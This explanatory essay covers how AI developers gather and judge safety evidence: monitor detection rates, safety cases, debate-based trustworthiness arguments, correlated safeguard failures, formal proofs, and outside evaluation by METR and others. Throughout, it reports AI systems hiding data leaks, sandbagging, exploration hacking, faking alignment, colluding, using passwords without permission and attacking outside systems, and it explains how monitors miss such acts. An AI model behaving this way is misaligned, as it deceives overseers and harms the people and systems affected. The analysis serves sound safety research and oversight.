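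A single average score would be a poor choice, as Astra's results show. Its score for monitoring by actions alone rose partly because its final answers more often acknowledged the hints it had used, which was a real improvement. But in one test the score rose because Astra was clumsier than GPT-5.6 Sol at hiding a leak of confidential data, and OpenAI found no sign that it intended to hide any less. An average can also hide an important failure among unimportant successes. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be visible without the reasoning, but deliberate underperformance often isn't. A limit should therefore set a separate mark for each behaviour and give most attention to those that only the reasoning can reveal.

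The g-mean² score also doesn't account for how rare misbehaviour is. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding agent, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, for example because Astra used a password without permission. The flags are unconfirmed, but they suggest a plausible rate of about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, a million tasks a day would include about 600 serious cases. The table compares three imaginary monitors, assuming that a person takes ten minutes to review each flag.

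| Catches | Clears | g-mean² | Cases missed a day | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are real | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 0.79 | 120 | 9,994 | 4.6% | About 220 |
| 99% | 80% | 0.79 | 6 | 199,880 | 0.3% | About 4,200 |
| 80% | 99.95% | 0.80 | 120 | 500 | 49% | About 20 |

The three scores are almost identical, but only the last monitor would be practical if people had to review every flag. The middle one could still be the best choice if a flag only made the agent try again. Korbak and colleagues argue that monitors that raise many false alarms can be useful when retrying takes few resources. A company could then catch 99 per cent of cases by repeating a fifth of its tasks. The tolerable rate of false alarms therefore depends on what happens after a flag, and a pass mark that omits this is incomplete.

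The detection rate a monitor needs depends on the harm. If it missed 120 misused passwords a day, the company could still investigate and repair the damage. But if a system attempted something irreversible once a year, a monitor that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would leave a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, a million times Russell's looser limit. No plausible monitor could reduce the risk to that limit alone. The developer would also need evidence that the system is aligned well enough to make such attempts extremely rare.

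By the rule for clean trials, proving even a 99 per cent detection rate takes about 300 known cases with no misses. At the rate of Astra's flags, finding 300 cases would take nearly half a million tasks, and something other than the monitor under test would have to identify them. OpenAI's figures put its monitor's false alarm rate at no more than 0.06 per cent, even if all 34 flags were wrong, but they don't measure how many serious cases it missed. Developers can create cases by instructing models to misbehave, but that behaviour may not resemble real misbehaviour. Natural cases also become rarer as alignment improves.

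The missing detection rate matters for a decision OpenAI has already made. It released Astra despite the fall in monitorability because its evaluations found the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had received 73 flags on the same tasks. But some of that evidence came from monitoring. Suppose that all the flags were correct and that the monitor caught 90 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious cases. GPT-5.6 Sol then had about 81 such cases. If Astra had just as many, the monitor must have caught only 42 per cent of them. A fall that steep seems unlikely, so Astra probably did behave better on these tasks. After a few more declines in monitorability, though, OpenAI would have no good way to tell whether a drop in flags meant that the model had improved or that the monitor was missing more of its failures.

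A minimum level of monitorability would therefore work better as a condition for relying on other evidence than as proof of safety. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests how to watch for its loss, by breaking successful monitoring into a chain of five conditions, each with an indicator that developers would publish. One condition is that reading the reasoning adds something to watching the actions, and the warning sign is a shrinking gap between the scores for the two. Astra's gap narrowed because its score for reasoning fell and its score for actions rose. A regulator could require a developer to stop if the gap fell to a set minimum, until the developer had another way to check the behaviours that actions don't reveal. Korbak and colleagues propose a milder response that needs no regulator. If monitorability degrades during training, the developer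 can go back to an earlier version of the model.

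## Assembling the evidence into an argument for safety

After testing, auditing and monitoring a model, a developer has a lot of evidence with known gaps. The model may have recognised the tests, and the audit may have missed a hidden flaw. Somebody still has to decide whether the evidence as a whole justifies the next step. Several dangerous industries make that decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI. In this version, a developer estimates the chance that its systems will cause a catastrophe over a fixed period and shows that it is below an agreed limit, such as 0.1 per cent.

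### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to look over its prescriptions for a year. The model can attach a warning to a prescription but can't change one, and pharmacists go on checking everything themselves. An invented safety case for this might run as follows:

| Part | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|
| Claim | Using the model for a year will not cause a patient's death. |
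| Sub-claims | The model cannot change a prescription. False warnings will not lead pharmacists to replace a correct dose with a fatal one. Pharmacists will catch as many errors as before. |
| Evidence | Engineers tried to make the model alter the prescription database and failed. In a trial with 2,000 prescriptions, pharmacists overruled every dangerous false warning. Records show how many errors pharmacists caught last year. |
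| Assumption | Nobody gives the model new permissions during the year. |
| Defeater | Pharmacists may come to trust the model and stop looking closely at prescriptions it has not flagged. |

A defeater is a possible fact that would invalidate a step of the argument. If this one is true, last year's records are still accurate, but they describe pharmacists who had no model to rely on. The hospital could plant fake errors each month and count how many the pharmacists catch. If the count falls, the safety case no longer holds.

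The three sub-claims also support the main claim only if the model has no other way to cause a death. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation that requires the writer to defend that step separately. The hospital would struggle to do so, because too many warnings could delay an urgent drug, and none of the sub-claims covers delay. Omissions like this are a known weakness of safety cases. Clymer and colleagues cite an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry proposed "risk cases" instead, so that examiners would concentrate on finding possible failures.

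*Safety Cases* expects developers to write their argument when they want to deploy a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify finished systems, whereas safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a product's life. This criticism matters most when developers are deciding whether to train a model further.

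### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds, which they illustrate with reasons to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security company may say that the diamond is safe (deference).

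To argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, a developer lists the ways it might do so and builds harmless versions of the tasks involved. The developer then trains the model on human demonstrations of those tasks and shows that it still fails, preferably by a wide margin. This can be strong evidence, and developers already know how to gather it. But Clymer and colleagues expect that a model able to do half of a large economy's mental work would also have some of the dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the other kinds of argument lack established methods, and that developers will need them as the stakes rise.

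An inability argument can fail before the model becomes dangerous, because the tests may stop being hard enough to show that it isn't. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk from AI automating its research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because models had saturated the tests. METR had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also objected that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. By August, Anthropic was less confident about its strongest internal model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

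Containment can limit what a capable system reaches, but people are unlikely to foresee every way a superhuman system might get around those limits.

A trustworthiness argument has to show that a system that could cause harm won't. In one approach that Clymer and colleagues describe, several AI systems check each other, so that a single lapse does little damage. The developer then lists everything that could make them all misbehave together and rules out each cause in turn, including the possibility that the systems are faking good behaviour. This is easier than showing that no input could trigger bad behaviour, but the argument fails if the list is incomplete. It also doesn't cover a large change in conditions, such as a move from work that people can grade to work they can't.

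The other way is to find out what the system believes. If researchers could read a system's beliefs from its network, and those beliefs were reliable, people could accept a plan they didn't understand as long as the system believed it was harmless. In principle this works at any level of ability. But as of 2024, nobody had definitively located a language model's beliefs, or shown that it had any apart from its predictions of what internet users believe.

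Deference means accepting an AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe. The adviser has to be at least as good a judge as human experts, which people can check fairly easily, and it has to report its judgement honestly. Showing that it is honest requires a trustworthiness argument about the adviser, so deference only moves the problem to a different system. This still helps if the adviser is weaker and easier to examine than the system it judges. Clymer and colleagues suggest using each trusted system to develop and check a slightly stronger one, which is another chain of overseers.

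### The debate safety case, claim by claim

Buhl and colleagues wrote the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument. They imagine a slightly superhuman agent that does research inside an AI company, and they want to rule out sabotage, such as a paper with false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, doing what would take humans a week or two, and returns a paper. Developers then reset the data centre.

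The agent learns through debate. In experiments, debate has helped judges mainly when they lack information that the debaters have. In the version Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one player, Alice, breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The safety case has four main claims, all of which must hold.

The developer must show that training has worked, meaning that neither player could do much better by playing differently. This requires a proof that such players could exist with realistic computing power, and evidence that scores have stopped improving. But scores might also level off because a model is holding back. If Alice hides a winning argument from people by never trying it, training can't reinforce that argument. Researchers call this exploration hacking. One possible check is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's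 score hardly drops, Alice probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking robustly, and call this "a major gap". They also claim that it is the main way training could fail, but they leave the evidence for this blank and describe it as mostly a hunch.

Next, the developer has to show that good play in a debate produces true answers, apart from a small share of errors. Nobody has an answer key for superhuman research, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, far too long to run, in which a judge considers every possible argument and counterargument. A real debate follows only one path through these arguments, but it gives some evidence about the full procedure's answer, just as a single game of Go between strong players gives some evidence about which moves are best. The developer has to prove that debate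 reaches nearly the same answers as the full procedure, and then show that the full procedure is mostly right.

The proof fails if a player can win with an argument whose flaw neither side has enough computing power to find. A newer form of debate may prevent this, but only if small errors in the estimated probabilities don't change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues aren't sure how to support that condition, so they leave its evidence blank too. If the condition fails, their method returns no answer, which makes it less useful but not unsafe. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure, because training averages out random mistakes but not shared biases.

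The agent must also stay honest after deployment. Developers would keep training it with debates about its answers and actions to correct any drift. Buhl and colleagues consider this argument straightforward if the developer sets up the training properly and no single error does much harm before the next update.

The remaining claim is that a small error rate is safe enough. Sabotaging a paper without detection should take several bad actions, so the developer calculates how likely the agent is to take that many in one run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1 in 1,000 of them is bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If bad actions are independent, the agent takes at least ten in about one run in 9 million, but if sabotage requires only two, it takes enough in about one run in four.

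Those figures would be badly wrong for an agent that chose when to misbehave. It could behave perfectly in nine runs, take ten bad actions in the tenth, and still have the same average error rate. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for runs to coordinate, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

The claims about continued honesty and tolerable errors both fail if a single mistake could be catastrophic, as it probably could with the most dangerous superhuman systems. The sketch might still justify using an early system for alignment research under careful conditions. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

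### What companies argue today

Anthropic's risk reports argue mostly from observations of existing models. The February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which has numbered claims, argues from experience with earlier models and from the incentives in training. It then reports that an alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals, and claims that the model couldn't have undermined that assessment, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks.

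METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it considered several sub-claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Part of its confidence also came from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, which is evidence that nobody has when deciding whether to release a model for the first time.

In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security specialists. These ratings are verbal, so readers can't compare them with a numerical limit. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse, which had affected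 its assessment of chemical and biological risks. An assumption of the safety argument had been false for eleven months without anyone noticing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomes the company's willingness to publish such problems when it didn't have to.

The August report describes eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. Its most important claim is that Anthropic's models probably can't work against the company without leaving signs that its monitoring would detect. Several other claims depend on this one, because they use the absence of such signs as evidence against severe misalignment.

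This is a reasonable argument for a model with limited abilities, but it is partly an inability argument and will weaken as models get better at hiding what they do. The debate sketch could apply to a somewhat superhuman agent, but much of the evidence it requires doesn't exist.

### When several safeguards fail together

A developer may hope that several imperfect safeguards add up to a strong one. Suppose a dangerous action gets through only if a behavioural test, a monitor and an audit all fail, and each fails 5 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability:

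$$0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.000125 = \frac{1}{8{,}000}$$

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the time, a single cause defeats all three. The chance of complete failure is then at least 1 in 100, or 80 times higher. The table keeps each safeguard's total failure rate at 5 per cent and shows what happens when the developer adds a fourth:

| Safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.0125% |
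| Three, with the shared cause | 1.007% |
| Four, all with the shared cause | 1.0003% |
| Three with the shared cause, plus an unrelated one that fails 20% of the time | 0.2% |

Adding a weaker safeguard whose failures are unrelated to the first's helps far more than adding another good one with the same flaw. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers often prioritise techniques that fail for different reasons, even if they fail more often.

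Several safeguards on a superhuman system could fail from a single cause. A model that recognises when it is being examined might pass both the tests and the audit. Monitors trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and copies of one model may all misbehave for the same reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificing themselves for the group's success. A safety case that relied on those agents to restrain one another would probably have failed.

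A developer should therefore multiply failure rates only if it has evidence that the failures are independent. By the rule for clean trials, confirming a joint failure rate below 1 in 8,000 would take about 24,000 independent attempts to get past all three safeguards, all of them unsuccessful. Some of the attempts would also have to be made by the kind of system that might defeat all three safeguards at once.

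An argument needs every step to hold, whereas one working safeguard may be enough. If each of the four claims in the debate case had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66 per cent. Buhl and colleagues hope to combine the debate case with arguments from tests and from the model's internal state, which could help considerably if the arguments fail for different reasons.

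### Mathematical proof

Instead of estimating how often a system fails, a developer could try to prove that it won't. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this for systems whose failures would be too dangerous to discover by testing. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
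- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or that the probability of a violation is below some bound.

One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The specification would list the forbidden sequences, and the world model would describe how the machine turns instructions into DNA. The verifier would check a proof that no instruction produces anything on the list.

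This method suits superhuman systems because people only need to understand the verifier, which can be a few hundred lines of code, just as they would when checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A system would gain nothing by recognising that it was being examined, since a valid proof covers every input in the model. The system could also submit a proof with each plan, and people could carry out only the plans whose proofs the verifier accepts.

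The obvious objection is that the real world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof about *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

This makes the uncertainty explicit, but the guarantee weakens quickly. With an error rate of 1 in a million per step, it falls to about 37 per cent over a million steps. Keeping it at 99.9 per cent would require an error rate of about 1 in a billion.

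They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but people may not be able to inspect the AI's model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for human behaviour, where a model may not be both readable and accurate. They suggest allowing for a range of possible human responses. This is safer than predicting one response, but if the range is wide enough, it will include a response that leads to harm, and the proof will fail.

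Their most general reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful, but it doesn't make them true. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that even accurate predictions aren't enough to infer safety, because errors in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models which are both predictive and open to formal analysis, but for now this is mainly a research vision.

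The specification may be even harder. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could specify something easier to measure, such as hospital admissions, but a capable system might keep admissions low by, for example, discouraging sick people from seeking help.

### What the software proofs show

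In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported a large advance in formally verifying software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. Work of this kind used to take experts years, so the result supports Dalrymple and colleagues' prediction that AI could do much of the labour of writing proofs.

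The proofs cover a much easier problem than the safety of an AI system. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 small programs, which engineers normally use to feed random input to the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The world model is a processor and an operating system, which people designed and can describe exactly. The specification is short because almost everyone agrees on what a crash is.

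Even so, a library could satisfy that specification and be useless, for example by giving wrong answers without crashing or by exiting immediately. The proofs don't cover larger inputs, other ways of calling the library, or a faulty chip. They also concern ordinary code that Claude analysed, so they don't guarantee anything about Claude's own behaviour.

As proofs get easier to write, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, make this point about software in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). Mathematics has the same problem, although its statements are unusually precise. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI (13 per cent) didn't state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

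Proof is therefore most useful for narrow parts of a larger safety case. In the hospital example, engineers might prove that no output from the model can change a prescription, which would be stronger evidence than trying and failing to change one through the model. The engineers would still have to watch the pharmacists to find out whether they had stopped checking.

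## Having the claim examined by outsiders

The company that writes a safety case usually also decides whether the argument is good enough, even though it loses money if the answer is no. Its staff may be sincere and still overlook a weak step. For example, when METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only after considering evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

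Staff can find problems too, but they can't make their leaders act. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### What an examiner needs

An outside examiner needs access to the evidence, the expertise to interpret it, independence from the company, freedom to publish, and the power to stop a release. Companies now accept the need for access, expertise and independence, at least in principle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim of access as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Expertise includes knowing how a test can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to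 share its developers' aims. Independence means that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it for money or operations.

That last condition is hard to meet in full. METR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free use of them. Even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on these companies for future access.

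Reviewers' freedom to publish matters most when their findings are bad. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But the public would probably never hear of a vetoed review, so published reviews can't show how often a company would use such a right.

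AI evaluators such as METR have almost no power to stop a release. They can only say that they find a developer's evidence unconvincing, whereas a drug regulator that is unconvinced by a trial can keep the drug off the market.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears directly on whether Anthropic had reached the twofold acceleration threshold in its safety policy.

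From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain them. METR interviewed about 15 staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance. The work was small for such an important question. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, which over eleven weeks comes to about half a year of one person's work.

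Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4.

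METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would still have sped up to about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

Access to the unreleased models made a difference to these findings. Their scores make it much less plausible that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from the public models alone. METR also saw how far staff impressions can differ from results. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right, because a researcher who sets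 up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait a week for the training run.

In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording may have been true, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

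In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this on November 5, almost four months later. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it would by then have made progress that used to take more than seven months.

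### Most of the key evidence stays private

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it made the cuts so that confidential details wouldn't help its rivals go faster.

Under the approach to risk assessment that METR set out in October, a company may redact non-public information, but METR keeps the right to disclose that the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. The November assessment therefore opens with a statement about the redactions and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to leave out.

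Marking redactions is far better than making them silently, since readers at least know where the gaps are. They still can't check the reasoning, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". One of METR's most important findings was that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so an outsider who doubts the finding has almost no reasoning to examine.

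Redaction doesn't always weaken an outside review this much. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR was able to say in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. How fast a company is improving its models is probably harder to discuss in public, because the evidence would also help its competitors.

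Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that public evidence makes an evaluator trustworthy. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but wants readers to be able to form their own view of the difficult judgements. Otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and a company can hire the friendly one. She also says that competitors mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because private exchanges raise legal and social difficulties. By her standard, the November assessment was a partial success. She had not seen the unredacted version when she concluded that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

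### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR this access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the METR team has six members, and their access nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Also according to the report, Anthropic supplies their computers and desks but cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

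An outside evaluator who works in the developer's offices can ask for the internal version of a safety claim before the public one appears, and can notice evidence that nobody thought to send. But as in other industries, inspectors who share an office with the people they inspect may come to adopt their views. Rotating the evaluators, or using several who don't coordinate, should help.

Anthropic also publishes its own measurements of AI's share of its research, its oversight of agents, and its use of computing power. Outsiders can use such figures to make forecasts. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. But Anthropic chooses what to measure and collects the data, so an examiner still has to check how it produced the numbers.

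### What the rules require

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord calls on companies to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and to have both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that monitoring. Under the accord, an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and ensures that the problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

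State laws are binding but mostly concern disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. Illinois went further with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

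Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it.

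| | Access | Expertise | Independence | Freedom to publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Specialists in frontier models | No fee, but free use of models | Conclusions, yes; evidence, after redaction | None |
| White House Accord | Enough to check the company's controls | Depends on the auditor | External auditor | Reports go to the board | Only the company itself |
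| SB 53 (California) | No annual audit | No examiner | Protection for whistleblowers | The company publishes its own framework | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No annual audit | No examiner | No examiner | The company publishes its own framework | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Annual audit from 2028 | Depends on the auditor | Independent auditor | Depends on the terms of the audit | None |
| Paris Call | Testing "where appropriate" | Depends on the tester | Outside testers | Depends on the terms of the test | None |

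None of these arrangements requires a company to get an outsider's permission before a release. Annual audits are also infrequent for this industry, since a company could train a model, use it internally for months and replace it between audits.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a stricter law based on five principles. Two would limit the speed of development, and the other three are risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Anthropic has long supported required risk assessments for commercially released models, and it already uses embedded evaluators voluntarily. A law would extend the use of embedded evaluators to companies that don't want them, and would prevent Anthropic from ending it after an unwelcome finding. The law would still need to specify who acts on such a finding.

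### The danger of leaks

Each outsider given access might leak a secret or have it stolen. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left open by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

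METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, which limits what any one person could leak (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Working on Anthropic's own computers should reduce the risk of leaks further, because the most sensitive data never have to reach METR's systems.

Publication is a harder problem. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He has a point, since publishing ways to do AI research faster would speed up the process METR was worried about. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive was behind any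 one of them.

One answer is to let more people see the full evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A closed review by government scientists or a second evaluator would probably work better. The reviewers could check whether METR had read the evidence correctly and challenge redactions that protected only the company.

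### Examiners less able than the system

Outsiders who can't judge a superhuman system's work unaided have no advantage over the developer's staff. But much of an examiner's job is to check how people have used the evidence. METR needed care and access, not superhuman ability, to find the miscounted survey answer and the factor of 1.97.

Examiners can also use AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used its free tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis, so Claude presumably helped measure its own rate of improvement. That seems harmless for fitting a curve to benchmark scores. But to judge whether Claude was deceiving people, examiners would need a model from another company and some evidence that the two models wouldn't make the same mistakes.

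A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra, is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and companies' statements about it are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She would therefore rather have outsiders investigate the risk themselves, as scientists do, than audit the companies' claims. METR's work at Anthropic fits this approach, because the evaluators chose their own methods. According to Mowshowitz, the team also hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, which helps its credibility.

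Sometimes an examiner will have to conclude that they can't tell whether a system is safe. Apollo Research said roughly this about GPT-6 Astra's alignment. OpenAI released the model, and no rule required it to prove the model was safe first. Under such a rule, Apollo's conclusion would have counted against release unless other evidence showed the model was safe.

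## Working out when waiting is worth its cost

A developer may finish its tests, have outsiders examine its argument, and still be unable to show that its system meets the safety success criterion. If it waits, the system may become safer, but people go without the benefits in the meantime. Waiting is worth its cost as long as

$$\Delta p \times S > B + R$$

Here Δ*p* is how much the wait lowers the probability of a catastrophe, *S* is what the catastrophe would destroy, *B* is the benefit people lose by waiting, and *R* is the expected harm from any dangers that waiting adds.

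### A year's delay, counted in lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 60 million a year. If a superhuman system would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lose 60 million lives. But with 8 billion people alive, each percentage point by which the delay reduces the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone saves 80 million expected lives. The delay therefore breaks even if it reduces that risk by 0.75 percentage points. For example, cutting the risk from 5 to 4 per cent would save 20 million lives on balance, while cutting it only to 4.5 per cent would lose 20 million.

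The example rests on four assumptions:

- Only people alive today count, and every death counts the same.
- The system would end all deaths, which is very generous to the case for haste.
- The catastrophe can happen only when the developer launches the system.
- Waiting adds no dangers of its own.

Changing the assumptions moves the break-even point a long way:

| Assumption | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
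|---|---|
| As above | 0.75 percentage points |
| The system would only ever prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| Years of life count, and the system adds 10 years to each life it saves | 0.19 points |
| Years of life count, and everyone who survives lives another 1,400 years | 0.75 points |
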